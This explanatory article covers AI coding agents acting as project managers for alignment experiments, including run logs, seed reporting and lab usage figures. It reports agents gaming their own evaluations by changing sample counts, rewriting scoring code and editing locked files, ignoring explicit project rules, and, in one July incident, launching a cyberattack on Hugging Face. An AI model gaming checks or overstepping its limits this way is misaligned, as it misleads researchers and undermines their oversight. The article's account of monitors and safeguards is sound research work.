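# AI agents as project managers for empirical alignment research

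## What does it mean for an AI agent to manage alignment experiments?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and why they sometimes fail to. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train or prompt a language model, measure how it behaves, change something and measure again. The number of runs grows quickly. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) describes one session of more than 20 hours that produced over 40 documented experiments on training methods for language models. Someone has to track which run used which data, judge whether the comparisons were fair, and decide what to try next.

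The worker in that session was a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. Claude Code and Codex are well-known examples. A coding agent acts as project manager when it keeps track of experiments, enforces the project's rules and proposes follow-ups. Writing a training script on request is a different job, though the same model may do both. The manager maintains the research record, which consists of the code, configurations, logs, results, summaries and write-ups that later readers rely on to know what happened.

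In January 2025, alignment researchers still did most of this by hand. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez advised newcomers to keep a table of experiments in Notion, a note-taking service, with columns for name, tags, people involved, last update and status. Each experiment got a folder with the date in its name. Team members posted daily updates, and before starting a run they asked each other what result they expected and whether they were changing too many variables at once. They reviewed one another's code, since a single bug could ruin weeks of results, and saved the identifier of the exact code version next to the output. Language models already helped with the coding. Hughes and Perez had also tried Devin, an early software agent that cost $500 a month. It got stuck on the wrong version of Python, but they guessed that automated research would eventually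 look something like it. Researchers can now hand nearly every chore Hughes and Perez listed to an agent.

### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know whether training a chatbot to sound warmer also makes it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users who are wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran this experiment on five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The details here come from their study, except for the AI manager, which is added for illustration.

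Managing an alignment experiment starts before any training, when the agent records the question, the expected result and the benchmark that will be used to judge the outcome. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The agent records the choice early because different benchmarks can point to opposite conclusions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested successive training stages of SmolLM3, a small open model, on three sycophancy benchmarks. The version trained to follow instructions abandoned correct answers under pressure less often than the raw pre-trained model (53.4% versus 65.9%). But it agreed with the user's opinions more often (91.8% versus 71.4%) and scored higher on a measure of face-saving in personal advice (76.6% versus 41.2%). A team that picked its benchmark after seeing these results could report either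 that this training reduces sycophancy or that it increases it.

The next step is to build the dataset. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots, had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer tone while keeping the content, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. Because any further training can shift a model's behaviour, they also made a cold version of the same replies for three of the models, to test whether warmth was the cause. At this point the manager checks that there is a baseline, meaning the untouched model scored in the same way, that there is a control, and that no prompt appears in both the training data and the test. These checks are dull and fairly easy to automate.

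That last check protects the held-out test, which is kept away from whoever is developing the method so that it can show whether a gain is real. Ibrahim and colleagues used a separate pool of 1,500 prompts to decide how long to train, settled on two passes through the data, and measured accuracy on other question sets. If a coding agent had tuned the training length on the accuracy questions, those questions would have been a much weaker test of the method.

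The configuration is a file of settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes. On the open models, Ibrahim and colleagues kept these settings identical for warm and cold training. They couldn't do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI's training service exposes only a multiplier on the learning rate. They used a multiplier of 0.25 for the warm version and 0.1 for the cold one. The exception was sensible, but a detail like this is easily left out of a summary written three weeks later unless the manager logs it.

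The manager may then start the training runs itself or hand each one to a subagent, an agent that another agent launches for one piece of work. Subagents help because training logs quickly fill a context window, the limited text a model can take into account at once, and each subagent has its own. Zimmer and colleagues found that agents would keep results in the context window and lose them when the software cleared or condensed it, so a manager has to write everything to files.

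Each version of the model should be trained several times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the data, and changing only the seed can produce a noticeably different model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same small model, trained on the same data with the same settings, got a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, and the spread between seeds was larger than the effect of any change they made to the data. They estimated that they would need about 11 seeds per version to establish their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points.

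The manager requires the list of seeds to be in the entry before the first run starts, and every seed on the list to be reported, including the ones that crashed. Otherwise an agent can keep rerunning the experiment until it gets a good number. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that reporting only the best run "identifies the luckiest draw".

Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o as a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. They compared its verdicts with human labels on 470 answers, half of which came from a separate test of harmful requests. A manager should make sure that the judge's version and instructions stay the same for the baseline and the new model, and should count the answers that never reach the judge. Yang and colleagues had to filter out incoherent replies from their pre-trained models, and this kind of filtering can affect a benchmark's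 results.

Analysis involves choosing which result to report. On plain questions, the warm models made about 7 percentage points more errors than the originals. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. Sycophancy in Ibrahim and colleagues' strict sense is only the difference, roughly 4 points, because a model that would have got the question wrong anyway isn't deferring to the user. An agent summarising the project could put either the 4 points or the more striking 11 points in the status line.

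Four points is also a small effect by the seed estimates above. If the variance were the same as in the Greek project, a team would want around 25 or 30 seeds per version to establish the effect in a single model. The variance may well differ, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against borrowing such estimates from other models and tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues had a different safeguard against a chance result, since accuracy fell in all five of their models.

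The manager now drafts the write-up, reports which runs finished and which departed from the plan, and suggests what to run next. It could suggest more seeds, or training data in which the chatbot disagrees warmly, an option Ibrahim and colleagues raise.

If the team takes up that second suggestion and asks for a chatbot that is warm without being sycophantic, the work becomes hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping what raises a score. This is a legitimate and common way to do machine learning, but an agent that tries a hundred variants will also find ones that suit the quirks of the benchmark. Keeping those variants is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that does not serve the purpose of the measure. For example, a chatbot that contradicts every user would score very well on a test in which users state only false beliefs.

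The agent running the experiment can do the same thing, even unintentionally. Zimmer and colleagues saw one agent change the number of evaluation samples to "speed up evaluation", which happened to improve its results and gave it an unfair advantage over the baseline. To catch this, a team can add a monitor, a model that reads another agent's code or transcript to look for rule-breaking. A managing agent that reviews its subagents' changes does some of the same work, but it is also responsible for the project's progress, which can create a conflict of interest.

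### Where the manager's work falls

The most detailed public map of AI research work is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), modelled on the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks and sorts them into six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which applies the scheme to a research staff whose agents by August put in about three workdays for every human one, describes the phases as follows:

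- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment and outside work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

The work of managing an experiment is spread across the phases instead of having its own, and only building is mostly somebody else's job. In the warmth experiment, suggesting the next run is part of deciding, and checking for a baseline, a control and a list of seeds is part of design. Under "run", Epoch AI has a group of tasks for monitoring runs, which includes watching them in progress, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run working properly again. This kind of monitoring has little to do with the monitor that reads transcripts.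 Comparing the result with the registered expectation is part of analysis, and status reports are part of communication.

The manager does a little work in nearly every phase of research, so figures on how far agents have automated each phase are weak evidence of how well an agent manages. Epoch AI rates every task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works end to end with little or no human involvement, but calls these ratings quite subjective. It also points out that the tests behind many forecasts leave out much of what research involves, and that fine-tuning a small model is different from coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion of success. A manager typically does this kind of coordination.

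### Three degrees of delegation

Researchers delegate work to agents in three degrees. In the first, the agent does individual tasks. In a typical case, Yang and colleagues used Claude models to help implement their methods, prepare figures, search for related work, and check that the equations in the paper matched the code. The researchers reviewed all of this work and kept the plan in their own heads and files.

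In the second degree, the agent manages the record and the queue of experiments, tracking what has run, what broke the rules and what could come next. People choose the question and approve anything consequential. In the third degree, the agent runs the whole project, from ideas to conclusions, toward a goal that people have set.

Several published scales of autonomy cover similar ground. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels, from an ordinary computing tool through single tasks and connected workflows to whole research programmes. The closest match to the second degree is level three of five in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an open model for mathematics and search. At that level, the AI manages routine workflows and people approve consequential decisions. But these scales measure how much people intervene, while the manager's role depends on which work the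 agent does. An agent that only keeps the log has hardly any autonomy, but everybody on the project depends on its records. The ZGCM-1 team found that no single level fitted its own workflow, because running experiments reached level four while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm never got past level three.

The first and third degrees have the most published evidence, probably in part because both produce something to score, a finished task in the first and a final result in the third. A good manager mostly prevents mistakes, which is harder to score.

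What exists on the second degree comes largely from outside alignment, and it consists of systems in which agents also do the work being managed:

- In a physics laboratory, *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) has Claude Opus 5 as "manager", on its own computer, with access to one agent that operates the instruments and another that runs calculations on a supercomputer.
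- For recommender systems, *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) separates a Research Agent, which compares experiments and writes proposals, from a Model Agent, which carries them out. Each proposal has four parts: the question, the code to start from, the change to make, and the evaluation with its criteria of success.
- The leader agent in *AgentJet* (2026), a system for training other agents, checks the result folders of running experiments at intervals. When a stage is complete, it compares the outcome with a plan registered beforehand and decides whether to continue.

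These are useful as designs, but their results reflect the performance of the whole system, so it is hard to say how much the manager contributed.

Evidence on the third degree can partly fill the gap, because an agent that runs a whole project must also manage itself. The best-known successes are from Anthropic. In *Automated alignment researchers*, from April 2026, a team of agents worked on training a strong model with only a weak one as its teacher. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the weak teaching leaves, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August, agents closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to perfect safety scores on ten problems, including sycophancy. In both cases people gave the agents a score to improve, which removes much of the judgement from managing. Anthropic expects the bottleneck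 to move to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting.

Agents do worse without a numerical target. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents worked on open questions that would take people weeks. Many of the failures were in project management. The agents lost track of the timeline and their resources, and ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to get a review. When a reviewing model criticised a study's design, they added caveats to the findings and continued in the same direction.

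## Who uses agents this way, and for which parts of the work?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much of their research their own agents do. The figures cover all the work of building a model, and alignment is only part of that. Both companies relied on AI models for much of the judging. Individual alignment researchers have described how they use agents in more detail, one project at a time.

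### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Most of its evidence was about use. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at OpenAI's list prices for outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. In total, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. In these figures, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

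The ratio of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday measures how long agents run, not how much work they do. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, summed across all parallel agents and subagents. A single agent running around the clock would supply nearly all of those hours. By October the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once.

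Spending rose faster than running time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that median spending in October was $2,400 a day, 62% above September, and that the 90th percentile was $23,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fits trend lines whose slope can change partway, and the monthly doubling in its title is the rate for the most recent period. OpenAI lists shifts to more expensive models among the possible causes of the growth, since they raise spending even when researchers ask for the same work.

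OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable rises in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output. Monitoring runs is part of a project manager's job, so its growth is some evidence that researchers are moving agents into that role.

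The small share for planning is harder to interpret because OpenAI counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes. A decision to drop an experiment takes one sentence, while a training script takes hundreds of lines, so an agent could shape many plans with very few tokens. However, OpenAI separately says that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Evidence other than token counts suggests that people at OpenAI have started asking the agent for technical help instead of asking colleagues. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions.

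They also ran more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any month since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew a lot over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to the agents.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents did what researchers asked of them, with tasks grouped by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

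These rates leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable, but it probably removes much of the work that a project manager is there to do. It is much harder to check afterwards whether an agent drew the right conclusion from a sycophancy score than whether a training script ran. Interpreting the score is a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks are the most likely to be excluded. The published rates therefore mostly describe crisp tasks, where the criteria are clear.

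On 18 November, OpenAI published new estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human intervention. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, so the new rates don't continue the September series. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents.

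That caution matters because success varies so much by type of work. OpenAI estimated, according to EconoTimes, that from August to mid-October agents working unassisted succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. If those were the only two kinds of task and agents never improved at either, the overall success rate would still rise from 36% to 57% as monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to three fifths. Monitoring is one of the categories that grew notably between January and August, so some of the improvement could have come from a change in the mix of tasks. Researchers have presumably also learned which jobs are worth delegating.

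Of these figures, the 79% for monitoring tasks comes closest to measuring an agent doing a manager's work, and it is encouraging. But a monitoring task succeeds most easily when nothing goes wrong with the run. If the agent misses a problem, the problem may show up weeks later in someone else's analysis, where a classifier might never connect it to the original session. Monitoring a run is also narrower than managing an experiment, since a run can finish without errors and still use the wrong baseline.

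The 25% is also easy to read too pessimistically. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) turned it into a 75% failure rate for complex inference coding, but the estimate covers only success without human intervention. The other 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it, and those may well have saved time.

In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and the amount of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work that people have to sort through. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

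An outside test gives the complaints about quality some support. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November study in which Kelly Hong gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Even so, the researchers said they would give up a lot to keep their agents. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. For computing power, the median answer was 30%. These answers show enthusiasm, but it's hard to conclude much else from them. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed a similar staff survey from Anthropic and concluded that its results provided little evidence about risk. The problems included the survey's sample size and framing,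 and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

None of these success rates is specific to alignment, but OpenAI does report effort by research area. Contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any area. OpenAI attributes this to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents launched a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). We can conclude from the rise that more people at OpenAI are working on safety, but not that agents have taken over a larger part of that work.

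How far the general figures apply to alignment research is a matter of judgement. An alignment experiment like the one on warm chatbots involves building datasets and monitoring training runs, as other AI research does, and there is no obvious reason why agents should be worse at those parts. The figures may apply less well to interpreting the results, because a drop in sycophancy can mean that a model has become more honest or that it has learned to pass the test, and a successful training run doesn't show which.

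### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, proposes three figures that labs could publish: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. For the first, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate was meant to cover all of the company's research and development, including work that nobody delegated.

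Anthropic uses "led" to mean level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, at which the AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A project manager would do much the same with a failed run. None of the measured work had reached level 5, the top of the scale.

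IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and grouped them into 378 detailed types. Claude then examined how each type of task gets done and how much of it AI does, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement. The index weights tasks by human working time, so types that take up more hours count for more.

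Anthropic's own models produce the ratings at both steps. Using a separate rater is better than having one model grade its own findings, but two Claude models may apply the same standard for what counts as leading a task. They also work from written records, which can make a task look more automated than it was. If an engineer spent an afternoon at a whiteboard working out what to ask for, the records may show only the request and the agent's long stretch of work afterward.

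The steep rise since February partly reflects how the index works. In August, over 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, but roughly two thirds of the work was shared between people and Claude without reaching the threshold for "led". With so much work at that level, a moderate improvement in the model or a moderate change in the rater's standards can move much of it over the threshold in a few months.

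Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% are not comparable. OpenAI measured how many of the tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent were finished, whereas Anthropic looked at the work as a whole and asked who did most of it. A lab that delegated only a few carefully chosen tasks could score high on OpenAI's measure and low on Anthropic's.

The 26% also does not show which part of the work Claude leads. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into engineering and research, and counts overseeing the training as engineering, along with writing code and setting up infrastructure. Much of an AI project manager's work would therefore be engineering. A single percentage covering both categories could rise a lot without agents having any more say in what to study.

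Neither company's figures show whether research is actually going faster. In an assessment published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the speed-up. The Rundown AI points out that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also concerns model capabilities, and there is no comparable index of progress in alignment, so nobody can say whether agents have sped that up by a similar factor.

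### Two alignment projects up close

Individual researchers' accounts show who did what and where the work went wrong, which the percentages can't. But METR (2026) notes that reports of what AI has contributed to research are biased towards successes, and people seldom write up the weeks in which an agent made no progress.

Florian Dietz delegated nearly all of one small experiment to Claude Code running Opus 4.6. Dietz had an idea called Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty and described it to the agent. Claude reduced it to a two-by-two design, in which each of two factors is present or absent, giving four conditions to compare. It then designed the protocol, wrote the code, generated the inputs, made 400 calls to language models and wrote the qualitative analysis. The experiment took about a day, including roughly two hours of Dietz's time.

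Dietz evaluated the responses with eight subagents instead of the more common script that sends each answer to a model judge with a short prompt. Each subagent first read the experiment's design and then assessed a batch of 50 responses. This was slower and cost more, but Dietz found the quality noticeably higher, and one subagent caught a bug in how the program had parsed the data.

In the same evaluation, a data problem affected 68% of the runs, but only one of the eight reviewing subagents flagged it. If the runs are the 400 model calls, 272 responses were affected. Each subagent read a batch of 50, so at least six read affected responses, and at least five of those didn't flag the problem. Eight copies of one model, given the same instructions, are likely to overlook the same things, so using eight reviewers can add little.

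Claude also departed from the agreed design, which called for subagents as evaluators. It began by writing ordinary evaluation code, although the decision was in the project's documents, and Dietz caught the mistake. Dietz's two hours also went into choosing the models and the evaluation method, and into disputing how Claude framed the work. Without this work, the experiment would still have produced a result, but quite possibly a wrong one.

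Clément Dumas uses an agent on a longer project and shares the research code with collaborators. Dumas works on model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find out what changed. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, described the arrangement in *Collaborating with Humans on Research Code*. Dumas gave feedback on the account and added a note.

In one session, a collaborator named Julian could not understand how some code had worked in July, since it should have crashed. Claude compared copies of the project from different points in its history and found that somebody had accidentally deleted a function while reorganising the code on 24 July. The results dated from 21 July, so they came from the version before the deletion. Claude then posted the timeline to the project's GitHub page. This kind of record-keeping establishes which version of the code produced which result, and people tend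 to put it off because reading through old versions is tedious.

Dumas steers the agent through a context file, a text file of project facts and rules that the agent reads at the start of each session. Its most emphatic rule forbids placeholder values and any code that catches an error and carries on. Such code keeps a service running in ordinary software, but it is dangerous in research because a script that fills a gap with a dummy value still produces a number, and that number goes into the results. Dumas changes the file whenever something is annoying. When Dumas objected to the way the agent waited for its subagents, Claude drafted a clearer instruction, which was added to the file as a new section.

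The post is weak evidence of how good the arrangement is. Claude wrote it at Dumas's invitation at the end of a productive session, and it doesn't count the sessions that went badly. Dumas's own note is also warm, comparing the experience to being a senior researcher with a very talented, sometimes opinionated assistant. Both accounts involve models that Anthropic has since replaced, so the particular mistakes may be rarer now.

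### What labs and independents hand over

Labs and independent researchers delegate much the same work. Agents write the code, run it and find the cause when it fails. Researchers also have models do a first round of grading, either of an experiment's outputs, as Dietz's subagents did, or of the agents' own sessions, as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

People mostly choose the research question themselves, in other sciences as well as in alignment. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked for suggestions when exploring a field, but they typically brought their own specific research questions and had the model refine or evaluate them. They followed up on about a third of the model's answers, and more often when the request called for more expertise. The Decoder's *AI coding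 agents can modernize research software* describes a similar division of work in eight projects to update old scientific programs, where people shifted much of their effort from writing code to verifying results.

The clearest difference between OpenAI and an independent researcher is money. OpenAI's figure of $2,400 a day is calculated at list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay. An independent researcher who paid those prices for 250 working days would spend $600,000 a year. Cost limits how many agents can run at once. It also limits how many random seeds a small project can afford, whether a person or an agent manages the runs.

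At OpenAI, agents replaced some of the help that researchers used to get from other teams. A small group sharing a code repository has no support desk, so when Claude worked out what had happened to Julian's code, it may have been doing work that nobody would otherwise have done.

Safeguards differ the most. Dumas almost always runs Claude with its permission checks off, so that it can open issues, propose code changes and post comments without asking first. At Anthropic, software inspects agents' actions before they take effect and blocks the dangerous ones. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Other software reads what the agents have already done and, according to IT之家, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which people review about 50.

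## How does an agent keep track of experiments over days and weeks?

A coding agent starts each session (one continuous conversation) with an empty context window, so it knows only what it can read about earlier work. Alignment projects last much longer than one session. Five seeds of one training run can take a weekend, and a team may return in March to a result from January. The agent therefore needs the project's history written down in files.

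*Epi* (2026) describes a research system designed around this limit. In each session, the agent inspects evidence, changes code and chooses the next step within a bounded context, while the state of the research is stored outside that context. Experiments keep running when a session ends, and a later session loads the saved state and continues the work.

### Context files, progress files and snapshots

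Anthropic's guide *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (2026) shows the simplest version. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at the company, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The agent worked for a few days with little steering. Unlike most alignment projects, this one had a trusted existing program, CLASS, to check the agent's numbers against, but the agent had the same memory problem.

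The context file, CLAUDE.md, held the goal, the design decisions and an accuracy target of 0.1% against CLASS. Claude Code keeps this file in context throughout a session, so each new session starts with the goal and the rules. The agent can also edit the file as it learns. This is useful for recording technical lessons, but it makes the file a poor place to keep any rule that the agent might have a reason to relax.

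The progress file, CHANGELOG.md, served as lab notes. Mishra-Sharma suggests that it cover the current status, finished tasks, accuracy at key checkpoints, known limitations, and failed approaches with the reason for each failure. One sample note records that a particular equation solver couldn't handle the system and names its replacement. Without such notes, later sessions repeat the same failed approaches. An earlier version of the guide, Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), called failed approaches the most important entries. It also advised telling each new session to read the file before writing any code.

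The agent saved snapshots with Git, the standard software for keeping versions of code. Each saved version, called a commit, has its own identifier. Mishra-Sharma recommends making a commit after every meaningful unit of work, so that nothing is lost if the computing time runs out mid-session. Commits also let Claude work out what had happened to the missing function in Dumas's project.

These files record only what the agent noticed, and it missed things. For a while it tested the solver at only one set of physical parameters, so an accuracy table from that period would have overstated the solver's accuracy. The finished solver agreed with CLASS to within 1% on its main outputs, but it was not acceptably accurate in every regime.

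### The run log

A progress file summarizes the project, and the agent updates it during the work, so it is a poor place to keep results. The agent can record them instead in a run log, with one entry per experiment. The log is append-only, meaning that the agent adds entries but never changes or deletes old ones.

The Sutro Group, whose members study how to train neural networks with less energy, keeps its log in a shared workspace called SutroYaro. Its *Peer Research Protocol* explains why the group wanted common rules. In March 2026, four people who had used different tools on the same practice problem compared their results. One person's agents had rewritten the measurement code to inflate their scores. Everyone now uses the same locked scoring program and log format, so that the group can merge entries from agents on different machines.

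Under the rules in the Sutro Group's *Claude Code Setup*, each experiment tests one hypothesis, changes one thing and includes a comparison with a baseline. The agent commits after every experiment and records failures as findings. According to the group's *Getting Started*, a new session first reads the context file, then a list of what the group has established or ruled out, then the queue of open hypotheses. For overnight work, the group recommends many short sessions, such as ten sessions of five experiments each. If one session crashes, the next continues from the files.

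Every entry also gets a class. A WIN improved the main measure, a LOSS made it worse, and an INCONCLUSIVE result fell within the noise. INVALID means the experiment produced no usable measurement. Separating INVALID from LOSS matters because a later session may otherwise mistake a crash caused by a typo for a failed hypothesis and abandon a good idea. If 5 of the last 20 entries are INVALID, the loop stops and waits for a person.

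The protocol's sample entry shows why the choice of fields matters. The entry is for a method that used 3 samples per bit instead of 5. A measure of memory traffic rose 32.5%, from 1,585 to 2,100, so the entry is marked LOSS. The accuracy field contains a perfect 1.0, yet the method picked the wrong bit in 20% of runs, which appears only in the free-text note. An agent that searched only the numbers would miss this. The entry also has no field for the seed or the code version. A separate rule in the Sutro Group's *Agent Infrastructure* requires the agent to record both in a results file before it interprets anything.

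In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a single agent designing an image classifier kept a run log for about ten weeks and roughly a hundred experiments. Before each run, it wrote down its motivation, any published work it was drawing on, the exact change and the computing budget. Afterwards it added the result and whether it had kept the change. At one point the researchers dropped this template to save tokens. They report that the agent's decisions became measurably worse, but they don't give the measurement.

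The agent was instructed to read the whole log at the start of each session, but the log eventually grew too long for it to take in. Safdar and Saadeldin then had the agent write a short synthesis to read alongside the log, and its later proposals became more coherent. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist Really Discover Knowledge* describes a similar setup in an agent called Albert, where the part that forms hypotheses reads both a knowledge base and the recent raw log. Keeping both seems wise, since a synthesis is easier to use than a log but harder to check.

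The agent also recorded a correct finding without the conditions under which it held. On a small set of images, it had found that switching off two ways of blending training images raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. It carried that setting over to a harder benchmark without comment, but there, switching blending back on gained 0.77 points. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend labeling findings with their conditions and retesting the main ones whenever the conditions change. An alignment team that moves from a small model to a large one would have the same reason to do both.

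### Records outside the agent's reach

An agent can still overwrite an "append-only" file unless software prevents it. The Sutro Group found that agents sometimes edited its locked measurement files, so it added a hook, a small program that runs before each edit and blocks the forbidden ones.

Storage can serve the same purpose more simply. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had each agent work in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and kept the important logs and code snapshots outside it to guard against accidental deletion. In *Athanor* (2026), a system in which teams of agents study how to train models, an agent submits a job, and separate services run it and record the scores in a history that all the agents can read. This prevents agents from miscopying scores or leaving out inconvenient ones, but they still write the notes that explain the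 scores.

### The autoresearch loop

Many of these systems share a basic routine called autoresearch, after a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. The agent proposes a change, such as a different learning rate.
2. It edits the training script.
3. It runs the script for a fixed time, so that one bad idea can't use up the budget.
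4. It reads the score.
5. If the score improved, it commits the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
6. It logs the hypothesis, the result and its reasoning, and starts again.

This loop is hill-climbing with a written record, and much of the practical advice is about keeping that record separate from the agent's working memory. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which applies the loop to medical AI, instructs the agent to send all program output to a file and search it for the score, because raw output would flood the context window. It also tells the agent not to write up its results from memory after the last round. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), the record is a plain table of each model's name, idea and scores, with the baselines entered before the loop starts.

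Restoring the previous version removes a failed attempt from the working code, so the log may be the only place a later session can find it. The Sutro Group chose to keep every experiment in its version history partly for this reason, since it aims to compare methods and not just improve one script.

Noise can also easily distort the decision to keep or discard a change. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept one change that raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, or one image in ten thousand, and later discarded another with the same gain. The project had no budget for repeating every accepted change with several seeds. Each kept change becomes the baseline for the next, so one kept by luck distorts later comparisons. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a related problem, the "confidence cliff", in which an agent's judgement of what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable as its successes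 accumulate.

### Predicting failure before the run

In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) built a stricter loop for aerospace research. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tuned the training of small neural networks that steer a spacecraft. On each turn it could only propose an experiment or ask to stop. A proposal was valid only if it included a hypothesis, how the change should work, a comparison with the best run so far, and a numerical threshold for failure. For example, the agent might write that a wider network should capture the manoeuvre better, and that the idea has failed if the craft still ends more than two metres from its target. A frozen method description goes further by fixing the whole experiment in advance.

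Recording the size of the expected improvement before an experiment makes it harder for an agent to explain away a bad result afterwards. Without that number, an agent that expected a large improvement and got a tiny one can call the hypothesis supported, and a later reader can't tell that the result fell short of the prediction.

Jain and Linares also kept two logs, one of only the runs that finished and one of every proposal, including crashes, invalid requests and attempts to stop. When a search ended, their software used the proposal log to reconstruct the leading configurations and reran them with fresh seeds. In a docking task, where lower scores are better, the best single run scored 0.33, but the same configuration averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds and varied a lot. Because the log held other configurations besides the winner, the software could also rerun a wider network, which averaged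 0.38, varied much less and became the official result.

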